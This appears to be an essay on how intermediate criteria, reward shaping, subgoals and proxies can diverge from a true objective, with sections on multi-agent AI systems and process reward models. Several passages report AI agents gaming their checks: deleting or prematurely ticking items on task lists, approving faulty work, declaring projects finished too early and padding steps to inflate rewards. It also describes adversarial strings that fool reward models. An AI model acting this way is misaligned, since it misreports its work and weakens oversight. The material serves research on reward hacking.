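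For example, two machines in a factory might work in sequence, each meant to process 100 parts an hour. If a fault limits the second machine to 60 and the first still runs at 100, 40 half-finished parts pile up every hour. The first machine should now run at 60, so a foreman who enforces the original standard does harm.

A polluting monopoly is a well-known case in economics. A monopoly usually produces too little, because it can charge more that way, but its low output also limits any pollution that nobody makes it pay for. Breaking up the monopoly without addressing the pollution may therefore leave people worse off, although each reform would be right if the other were already in place.

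The theorem gives no general rule for how far to depart from the original conditions, or in which direction. That depends on how the parts interact, and if they don't interact, the other conditions still apply. Anyone copying a criterion from a well-run system needs to check what that system could rely on. Very short function descriptions are good practice among programmers who can read each other's code, but Chacón Sartori's agents couldn't read each other's code and needed fuller descriptions.

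### Subgoals that undo each other

Whether a criterion is faithful can also depend on the order of the work. A classic example in artificial intelligence uses three blocks on a table. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block.

The aim consists of two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and a simple planner completes one before it starts the other. If it begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off again. If it begins with "B on C", it can do this at once, since both blocks are clear. But now A is at the bottom of a tower with C and B above it, and the planner has to take the tower apart to reach it. Either way the job takes five moves. The shortest solution takes three:

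1. Move C to the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote an early planning program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also shows why counting completed subgoals can be a poor criterion. At the start, putting B on C completes one subgoal, while moving C to the table completes none. A planner that chooses the move with the higher count would therefore put B on C, which leaves four more moves, even though moving C to the table would leave only two.

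In *Planning as Search* (1987), Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how they affect each other. Subgoals are independent if each action affects progress toward only one of them, so the solver can take them in any order. They are serializable if there is an order in which the solver can always complete them without undoing an earlier one. If no such order exists, they are non-serializable, and the solver has to undo finished work at some point. For example, placing the small pieces of a Rubik's Cube one at a time is a non-serializable set of subgoals, because the solver must temporarily disturb the solved part of the cube to place the next piece.

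The two subgoals in the block problem are not serializable in this strict sense, because a solver that puts B on C by the direct route cannot continue without undoing it. Adding "C on the table" as the first subgoal lets the solver complete all three in order without undoing any of them.

Good subgoals can greatly reduce search. A plan of 12 steps with three choices at each step has 531,441 possible sequences. If two known intermediate states divide it into three stretches of four steps, the solver has to search only 81 sequences per stretch, or 243 in all. This reduction depends on the intermediate states being on a good route. When subgoals are non-serializable, forbidding the solver to disturb any finished part can make the whole task impossible. For example, a programmer who rebuilds the core of an application often has to let some tests fail for a time, so it makes sense to require that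 they all pass only at the end.

### Paying for progress

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. Future rewards often count for less, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ* for some γ between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the learner may take a very long time to find it. Developers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress.

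Rewards for partial progress can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar danger in robot football, where a robot rewarded for getting the ball may touch it repeatedly and never try to score.

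Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner receives

bonus = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

on top of the ordinary reward. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change them in some environments.

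The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1, so that future rewards count in full. Over a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every term in the middle cancels. On a circular path the last state is also the first, so the total is zero. For example, a rider who passes through states with potentials of 2, 5 and 8 and then returns to the start receives 3, 3 and −6.

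In a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) compares the two kinds of bonus on a short track where each step has a reward of -1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward totals 2 and a step back totals -1. A rider who goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip and can eventually collect far more than 100. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and each round trip totals -2.

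If γ is less than 1, the total is γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). A single lap may bring a small gain or loss, but the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer, provided the potentials are bounded. Every infinite path from the same start therefore has the same total bonus, −Φ(*s*₀). Klassen notes that the value of every policy shifts by this amount, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

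Designers can reward subgoals in this way too. One of the original experiments used a grid where the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential depended on how many of these five subgoals the learner had completed. If the direct route to the goal took about 50 steps, each flag would raise the potential by 10. If the task also let the learner drop a flag, dropping it would lower the potential by 10.

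The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The bonus uses the same γ as the task itself.
- The potential depends only on the state, and the state includes everything relevant that can change.
- If γ is 1, the task is certain to end eventually, whatever policy the learner follows.
- Every state in which the task can end has a potential of zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the last assumption matters. A learner starts in a state with a potential of zero and can move to either of two goals. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ equal to 1, shaping brings the total to 110 for the first goal and 1,000 for the second, so the learner prefers the goal with no reward. Setting both potentials to zero restores the correct choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based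 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the same rule applies when a training run stops after a fixed number of steps. A learner that is halfway to the goal by then must lose the bonus for its progress, as if it had returned to the start.

The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested what should be the ideal potential, the true value of each square, on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

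The assumption about the state is easy to break when the subgoal changes during the task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) takes the potential from a language model's score for progress on the current subgoal, and concludes that even badly wrong scores cannot change the optimal policies. But its bonus uses the old subgoal in both terms, so the terms no longer cancel across steps when a new subgoal begins. Suppose the learner has just fetched a key and scores 1 on "fetch the key", but only 0.2 on the next subgoal, "open the door". The next bonus subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, and the learner keeps the difference. If it could drop the key and receive the first subgoal again, it might gain extra reward by doing so repeatedly. Using the new subgoal in the first term of the bonus would correct this.

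### Solving a subtask without its context

Some learning systems divide a task into subtasks and learn a policy for each. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Thomas Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the chosen division into subtasks. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks below it. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may fall short of the true optimum, because the division may rule out the best solution.

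In Dietterich's example, a robot must get from a room on the left to a goal in a room on the right in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The robot's first subtask is to leave the left room in as few moves as possible. Suppose it starts 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper. It takes the lower door and reaches the goal in 9 moves, although the upper door would have taken only 7, so its policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

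The programmer can fix this by assigning a value of −2 to leaving by the upper door and −6 to leaving by the lower. The criterion for the first subtask then takes the rest of the journey into account. But someone has to know these values, and they change if the goal moves. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and improves them by solving the problem repeatedly, which can take as long as solving the whole task undivided. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions giving the subtask the relevant information about its context instead. If the robot knows its destination while it is still in the left room, it can learn which door to use for each destination.

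Dietterich still chose recursive optimality for his own method, because a subtask solved without regard to its context is easier to reuse. A robot that has learned the quickest way out of a room can use it on any errand, though it won't always give the best result for the errand as a whole.

He also found that it is easy to define the end of a subtask badly. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts the second subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, just as the first subtask ends when the robot leaves a room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room, leaves it again and repeats this forever, completing a subtask each time. Counting the second subtask as a success only when the robot reaches the goal solves the problem.

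### Criteria that can never mislead

A faithful criterion only has to be right about the best option. A learner passes through many worse policies on the way there and may stop at one of them, so a designer might want a criterion that never favors the worse of two policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property for a true reward and a proxy, the reward the learner actually receives. The pair is hackable if, for some two policies, one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Ties do not make a pair hackable.

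One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. When the rooms differ in value, a proxy that counts each as 1 may or may not be hackable. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

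An unhackable proxy isn't necessarily faithful. The one that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives its highest score whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen, so the robot may leave the kitchen dirty. A proxy that gives every result the same score is also unhackable, but it is useless. A faithful proxy can be hackable. Suppose each of the three rooms is worth 1, but the proxy gives 3 for the kitchen and 1 for each of the others. The proxy is faithful because cleaning everything is best by both measures. But if the robot's battery lasts only long enough for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, the robot will clean just the kitchen, even though the other two are worth more together.

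Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are very rare when the learner may adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random. In that case, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Suppose three plans have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0 and 0. Among these plans alone, the proxy never reverses the true order. But a policy that follows the best plan one time in ten and the worst plan otherwise has a proxy value of 0.1 and a true value of 0.2. The proxy ranks this policy above the middle plan, even though the middle plan has a true value of 1.

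This result still holds when only policies that score well on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes at least some of them.

The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy that no learner would ever find. Their example is that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate at least somewhat with the true reward under an existing reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.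 A firm with a workable process may care most about this definition, since it wants to know whether optimising the new measure will leave it worse off.

### What someone has to know

Each of these results turns the question of whether a criterion is faithful into a question about the rest of the system:

| To rely on | Someone has to know |
|---|---|
| Separate scores without interactions | that no part's choice affects another part's score, options or resources |
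| Near-decomposability | an upper limit on the combined effect of all the interactions |
| Each team member's best response | that the overall value is smooth and has a single peak |
| A standard taken from an ideal system | which of the system's other conditions fail, and how the parts interact |
| Subgoals completed in sequence | an order in which no later subgoal requires undoing an earlier one |
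| A potential-based bonus | the true reward, and every state in which the task can end |
| The best policy for each subtask | what each way of finishing the subtask is worth to the rest of the task |
| An unhackable proxy | how the proxy and the true reward rank every policy the learner might adopt |

The person or agent doing one part seldom has this knowledge, because most of it concerns other parts. The shaping theorem requires the least knowledge of the intermediate steps, since the optimal policies stay the same even if the potentials are poor estimates. But it works only if the learner also receives the true reward. McKean's machinery firm chose a proximate criterion because it could not trace how its deliveries affected its profit, and a potential-based bonus would not have solved that problem.

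## Where AI agents get their intermediate criteria

McKean wanted an analyst to choose a criterion carefully before starting on a problem. In an AI agent's work, different people or agents set criteria at different times. The game maker described earlier, which an engineer at Anthropic built with Claude, is a useful example because the engineer explained how the agents planned, tested and finished the work. The one-sentence request asked for a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small pictures used for characters and objects), character behaviours and a playable test mode.

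### Plans and task lists

The first agent, the planner, reached 16 features by adding animation, sound effects and links for sharing finished games, among other things. Anthropic's engineer had told it to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features, so part of the plan came from the engineer rather than the user. The later agents worked from this plan and had to deliver all 16 features to finish the job. When the engineer later left out the planner, the agent that wrote the program started at once and built too little.

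The engineer also told the planner to describe what the program should do and to leave most technical details open, since a wrong detail would carry over into everything built on it. But a list of features can still omit how a user moves between them. In the finished game maker, users had to create sprites and characters before they could fill a level, but the screen didn't show this. Each editor could satisfy its own entry in the plan while the program as a whole remained confusing.

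An earlier system at Anthropic used a much stricter list. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of company case studies on language models, one agent listed over 200 features before building a copy of Claude's website, each with detailed test steps and initially marked as not passing. The agent wrote the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to change or delete entries in JSON than in ordinary formatted text. An agent that can edit its own list could otherwise finish the job by deleting items. It can also mark items as complete too early. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work on such systems, describes agents that did this without checking that the features worked from start to finish.

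### The brief to a subagent

When an orchestrator delegates work, its brief becomes the subagent's criterion. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can consider at once. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests. The improvement was closely tied to the amount of text the agents processed, so it doesn't show how much dividing the work helped by itself.

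In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent could give subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. Such instructions didn't specify which years or industries to cover, or what the other subagents were already doing. According to ZenML's summary, subagents repeated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

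Teaching slides from UT Austin apply these four headings to a small problem, a schedule that keeps appearing in an outdated version. Under the brief, the subagent must report the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal repair. It may not edit files or redesign the system that produces the schedule, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes. This is far better than asking the subagent to be thorough, but the subagent can meet the brief by finding one real cause even if there is a second, and it doesn't have to report what else the repair might affect. The orchestrator has to consider other causes and side effects when the answer comes back.

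Anthropic considered such systems a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or whose parts depend heavily on each other, and noted that most coding work has fewer separate parts than research. This agrees with the results on weak interactions, since two searches about different companies hardly affect each other, whereas two changes to one program often do. An orchestrator could have protected the price service by adding a sentence to each brief, but only if it had information showing that both changes involved the stored prices.

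### Tests, rubrics and model judges

The agent that wrote the game maker drafted the criteria for each stage, and the agent that tested the program then reviewed them. The first agent was well placed to draft them because it knew what it was about to write, but the test did not cover anything that neither agent thought of.

The tester worked in a browser, where it could find faults like the one in the single agent's version, whose code for defining the characters was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. A test that checked only whether characters appeared would have missed this fault. Automated tests in ordinary coding work have the same limit, since they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check. An agent may also exploit weaknesses in the tests themselves, a problem that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures.

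Some qualities don't have a simple test, so the tester also used a rubric to score the product's depth, whether it worked, its visual design and the quality of its code. A stage failed if any score fell below its minimum. If the tester had averaged the scores instead, an attractive design could have made up for a broken feature.

A rubric's wording can change the work in ways its author doesn't expect. In a separate experiment on web design, the engineer gave the same rubric to the agent that made the pages and the agent that judged them. Its remark that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. Scores generally rose from round to round, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

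A model that applies a rubric also needs checking. At first, Claude tested superficially, and when it did find real faults, it convinced itself that they did not matter and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements to disagree with and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, and the standard Claude applied reflected a good deal of the engineer's own taste. Claude still missed things, such as a character that overlapped the platform it had landed on, and a wall in one level that the engineer could not jump past. In a later project, a program for composing music, it found that the record button did not record. But Claude cannot hear, so its feedback on the quality of the music was less useful.

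### Deciding when to stop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that continues until it achieves the goal or meets a stopping condition. An agent can be far from its goal when it meets a stopping condition, because a limit on time or money ends the work regardless of how much is left. In the brief about the schedule, an answer that arrives after 12 minutes may be a proven cause or just the best guess so far, and the orchestrator needs to know which.

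Agents often decide for themselves when they have finished. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes projects spanning several sessions in which later agents saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it neared what it believed was its context limit, so when it finished depended on the remaining space rather than the remaining work. Anthropic's engineers changed the scaffold to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped wrapping up early, and the engineer building the game maker dropped these restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the case as an example of how assumptions built into a scaffold go out of date.

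### Scoring the steps in training

Developers also set intermediate criteria when they train a model. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the solution, given the problem and the steps before it. The developer must then decide how to combine the step scores into one. If a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the sum is 2.8, the average is 0.7, the lowest score is 0.2 and the last is 0.9.

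How to turn step scores into one score for a solution depends on what the step scores mean. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) studied two families of process reward models. The Skywork models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed from the current point, so the last score is the natural one to use. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the paper uses its lowest score because one mistake can ruin a proof.

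With step scores, a learner can identify which part of a long attempt was good, which isn't possible with a single verdict at the end. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work in which process reward models improved mathematical reasoning when developers combined them with a search through possible solutions. But models in training have found many ways to raise the scores without improving the result.

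*ScalePRM* (2025) reports three ways models exploited step rewards. Where the rules did not fix the format of an answer, models attempted the given problem and then added unrelated problems that they could solve. When the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward and the verdict on the solution 60 per cent, the reward and the number of steps both rose steadily. Extra steps can raise the reward even when the solution is wrong. For example, if a wrong solution has two steps scored 0.4 and 0.8, their average is 0.6. Adding eight trivial steps scored 1 raises the average to 0.92, and if the verdict counts as zero, the total reward rises from 0.24 to about 0.37. A third method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and models trained with it wrote everything as a single step unless the developers added a penalty.

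*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that learned to critique other models' answers. The process reward measured how well its critiques matched those of human reviewers. At first it counted only the share of the human points that the model covered, so the model produced far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises points the humans had not made. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to look for repetition first.

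The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that adding up step rewards is a primary cause of such exploits, and that using the lowest future step reward instead greatly reduces them. Adding a step with a positive score always raises the sum but can never raise the minimum.

Tiwari and colleagues' experiments suggest that this helps against one kind of attack but not another. They searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. On the smaller Skywork model, such a string raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems from a different year's competition. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The attack was less effective on a larger Skywork model. The Qwen model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44, apparently because tokens that improved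 one step's score lowered another's.

They also trained a small language model on competition problems, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. Its rewards rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4 per cent of its answers were correct. The researchers attributed 43 per cent of the gain in reward to changes in style. With the Skywork reward model, the language model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. With the Qwen reward model, it wrote very little, because text with little content contains few mistakes. Low accuracy alone would not be surprising, since the problems were very hard for a model of this size. The stronger evidence that it exploited the reward is that the reward approached its maximum while accuracy did not change.

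### A web agent that works through subgoals

In these experiments, the step scores came with either no reward for a correct answer or one that padding could partly replace. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind kept final success as the main reward and supplemented it with subgoals. They studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. When they analysed failed attempts, they found that agents most often got stuck midway, repeating the same actions. This happened in 42 to 49 per cent of attempts by the untrained models.

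Their first system changes how the agent works but not its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and the current page and writes a short list of subgoals. If the task is to open the first item on a to-do list in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the subgoals are to log in, find the to-do page, review the items and open the first. At every step the agent reviews its actions and checks which subgoals it has achieved, whether it has completed the current one and what remains. On 165 test tasks, its success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from some of the sites, such as GitLab, where the rate rose from 30 to 50 per cent. On the forum site Reddit, the agent completed one task fewer than before.

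The second system uses subgoals in training. A separate model learns from successful attempts to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent completes the first of three subgoals at step two and the second at step four, the model is trained to predict 0.33 at step two and 0.67 at step four, rising linearly in between. The last subgoal counts as complete only when the whole attempt ends. The agent is then trained with a reward for final success plus a bonus for each increase in estimated progress, and it loses the bonus when estimated progress falls.

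Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, scored 6.4 per cent before any training on these tasks and 43.0 per cent after training with this method. Most of the improvement came from other parts of the training than the subgoals. Copying successful demonstrations had already raised the score to 30.9 per cent, and the same reinforcement learning without the progress estimates reached about 35 per cent. The subgoals therefore added roughly eight percentage points. Newer models would score higher with or without subgoals, so this difference matters more than the final score.

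Wang and colleagues also tested how well the subgoals agreed with the final goal. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed the larger share of its subgoals about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Requiring every subgoal to be completed worked less well as a test of success. About 79 per cent of the attempts that met this requirement had succeeded, but it would have rejected 40 per cent of the successful attempts, since agents sometimes found another route. These figures may somewhat overstate the agreement, because the team kept revising the instructions for writing subgoals by checking them against results of this kind.

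Both systems reduced the number of stuck agents but made stopping at the wrong place more common. After training, about 31 per cent of Gemma's attempts ended this way. Wang and colleagues think agents learn to stop because training rewards successful endings so highly. They also think the model judging success often checks whether the agent has reached the right page without checking the details of the answer.

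The bonus resembles a potential-based bonus, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not meet the conditions of the shaping theorem. The progress estimates change during training, and the formula leaves out the discount factor. It also has no rule that sets the potential to zero when an attempt ends. An agent that completes two of three subgoals and then stops on the wrong page can therefore keep its bonus for the two. This may have contributed to the wrong endings, though the experiments don't separate it from the other causes.

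### What happens when the subgoals are wrong

Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025), in *SCOPE*, deliberately damaged the subgoals of an agent that plays TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which the player gathers and combines materials. To make a birch trapdoor, for example, the agent must collect logs, turn them into planks and turn the planks into the trapdoor. A language model was given 50 example games and wrote a short program that divides any game into subgoals. The researchers then used the results to train two very small models, a "manager" that proposes the next subgoal and an "employee" that carries it out.

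To break the link between the subgoals and the game, they replaced some of the item names in the subgoals with the names of other items. The final goal stayed the same.

| Subgoals | Games won |
|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 58% |
| From the language model's program | 56% |
| None | 28% |
| From the program, 25% of item names replaced | 9% |
| From the program, all item names replaced | 2% |

Subgoals that matched the game doubled the success rate. The language model's subgoals were harder for a person to interpret than the hand-made ones, but this made little difference. Removing the quantities, so that "six planks" became "planks", reduced success, but the subgoals were still useful. Replacing a quarter of the names made the agent do much worse than it did with no subgoals.

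This is largely because the employee was trained to complete subgoals, not to win the game. With a quarter of the names replaced, the agent also completed only 29 per cent of its subgoals, so it probably lost many games because it could not complete the manager's subgoals. *SCOPE* doesn't test plausible subgoals that the agent can complete but that lead away from winning, which might do less damage or be harder to notice.

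Without a manager to revise its list of achievable subgoals, the employee won only 24 per cent of games. One failed step left it with unfamiliar materials, and the rest of the list no longer suited its position. Small chances of failure also compound. An agent that has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of a game's five subgoals will complete all five 59 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it will do so 77 per cent of the time.

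### Limiting the harm from a bad plan

A small model's plans can be much worse than those *SCOPE* used. Hounwanou and colleagues gave 20 tasks in a simple grid world to Qwen 2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model they ran locally, and compared its plans with subgoals written by hand. On average, the plans covered 54.8 per cent of the reference subgoals and contained 5.3 extra ones. They had eight subgoals each, while the reference plans had fewer than four. Many of the model's subgoals were small movements, such as turning to face a wall, where the reference plan would have the single subgoal of going to the key.

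These numbers depend partly on wording. A subgoal counted as a match if it contained at least half of the important words in the reference subgoal, so a correct step worded differently could count as both missing and extra. The audit also covers only one small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the plans of today's strongest agents.

Hounwanou and colleagues leave the plans as they are but limit how much a bad one can change what the agent learns to pursue. They use the language model's progress scores only to compute a potential-based bonus, which is added to the true reward. By the shaping theorem, a bad score can then slow learning but can't make a worse policy optimal. *SCOPE*'s employee lacked this protection because its training rewarded only subgoal completion.

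As explained earlier, their formula loses this guarantee when the subgoal changes. They checked the theorem on a three-state problem with four sets of potentials, some of them 10 to 20 times as large as the reward, and the best policy was the same each time. But this check could not have revealed the error, because the potentials depended only on the state and there were no subgoals to switch between.

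They have not yet tested whether the bonus helps an agent learn. In their one trial with a learning agent, they switched the bonus off because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The agent received the subgoals only as instructions and had to solve a puzzle with a key and a locked door. It succeeded in 9.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 28.1 per cent for an agent without a language model. Each agent had only three runs and a small fraction of the usual training, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

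The trial did reveal a simpler fault in the program that decided when a subgoal was complete. The program looked for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door", but the plans contained instructions such as moving down to reach a wall, so it never marked any subgoal as complete. In all three runs the agent kept the first subgoal of its plan throughout each attempt, and correct potentials would not have changed that.

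## Criteria that leave out what matters to the whole

The program in that trial failed because its test for a finished subgoal did not work. But even when a test works as its author intended and nobody cheats, it can lead to a bad result if it leaves out something the higher objective depends on.

Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, reports that Hitch and McKean's 1960 book describes four common mistakes of this kind. An analyst may overlook the absolute size of a gain or cost, set that gain or cost at the wrong size, use the wrong concept of gain or cost, or neglect spillovers. A spillover is a gain or cost that one part's choice causes in another part and that the first part's criterion does not count.

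### Ratios and the size of the job

Comparing plans by their ratio of effect to cost leaves out how much each plan achieves. Suppose a small plan produces 10 units of effect at a cost of 2, and a large plan produces 40 at a cost of 10. The small plan has the better ratio, 5 compared with 4. But if a unit of effect is worth as much as a unit of cost, the small plan has a net gain of 8 and the large plan a net gain of 30.

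In a 1964 example that Watts quotes, McKean compared two bombing systems. An old one, already on hand, would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion. The other would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion, or 4 per billion. McKean rejected the old system despite its better ratio of targets to cost, because it "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

Attaway's chapter in Quade and Boucher uses a graph of effectiveness against cost to explain the problem. The ratio of effectiveness to cost at any point on the curve is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. The line is steepest at the "knee" of the curve, where further spending starts to bring much less. A criterion that maximises the ratio therefore picks the knee, even if the user needs more effectiveness than the knee provides. Attaway advised against using the ratio unless the decision-maker doesn't care at all about absolute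 levels of effectiveness and cost.

It is better to compare plans by what the extra spending buys. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, argued that a government should spend more on an activity as long as the extra output is worth more than the other things the money could buy. In the invented example, the large plan produces 30 more units than the small one and costs 8 more. The ratio ranks the small plan first whatever a unit of effect is worth, but the large plan is better if a unit is worth more than about 0.27 units of cost. Between 0.2 and 0.27 the small plan is better, and below 0.2 neither plan is worth having.

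Choosing the option with the highest ratio of effect to cost is safe when all the options cost the same, since that option then has the most effect, or when they all have the same effect, since it is then the cheapest. These are the two usual forms of the method in Quade (1965), in *Cost-Effectiveness*, where the analyst either maximises output within a budget or minimises the cost of meeting a requirement.

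A ratio can also be safe if the buyer has a fixed budget and can repeat an option with the same result each time. Five small plans would cost 10 and produce 50 units, which beats the large plan. But repeating an option often produces less each time. A fifth agent searching a program for bugs may mostly find bugs that the first four have already reported.

Quade (1971), in *A History of Cost-Effectiveness*, describes an early case in which analysts corrected for size. In 1886 a board of the US War Department had to choose between a steel gun and a cast-iron gun for coastal defence. The steel gun delivered only 0.8 times as much muzzle energy per dollar as the cast-iron gun. The board wanted further analysis, so the analysts compared guns of equal power and found that a cast-iron gun would cost 0.8 times as much as the steel one. The board still chose steel because it had no evidence about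 how long cast-iron guns would last, leading European nations had tried and rejected cast iron, and an order for cast iron would delay the American steel industry. Comparing guns of equal power corrected for size, but muzzle energy still left out durability.

RAND had trouble with ratios in one of its own first large studies. In 1950 a team under Edwin Paxson finished comparing some 400,000 combinations of bombs and aircraft for the Air Force's next bomber. The team used three measures: damage done for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. Propeller-driven turboprops scored better than jets on all three, but the Air Force rejected the recommendation.

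*What Is the Best System?*, a RAND paper from January 1951, gave two reasons why maximizing output per unit of a physical input is usually a poor goal. Doubling one input seldom keeps doubling the output, and a weapon uses several scarce inputs, so getting the most out of one wastes others. Paxson's results show the second problem. The best bomber weighed about 107,000 pounds under the measure based on aircraft weight, but about 170,000 pounds under the one based on crews.

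Watts treats the study as a leading example of ignoring size. This is only partly fair to the first measure, because the team had fixed the budget, and maximizing damage per dollar under a fixed budget also maximizes total damage. The problem was the fixed budget, as critics at the Air University suggested that jets would be more efficient if the Air Force had more money. Its funding soon grew. President Truman had proposed limiting defence spending to $14.3 billion for the 1950 fiscal year, but after the Korean War began, the figure for 1951 passed $47 billion. The study also considered only a single strike, so its calculation gave no extra value to a bomber that returned and could fly again.

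Quade reported that by 1971 analysts had largely stopped writing "C/E", the ratio of cost to effectiveness. Anyone who compares AI agents by cost per task or per feature may still be tempted to rely on such a ratio. In the game maker example, the single agent probably produced more working buttons and menus per dollar than the three agents did, but its game did not work.

### Counting sightings where the aircraft already fly

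A raw count can mislead in a different way, because it depends on where people have been looking. Morse and Kimball describe a wartime case in which aircraft hunted for submarines in three neighbouring regions. To compare the regions fairly, they calculated a sweep rate:

sweep rate = (sightings ÷ hours flown) × (area ÷ number of submarines present)

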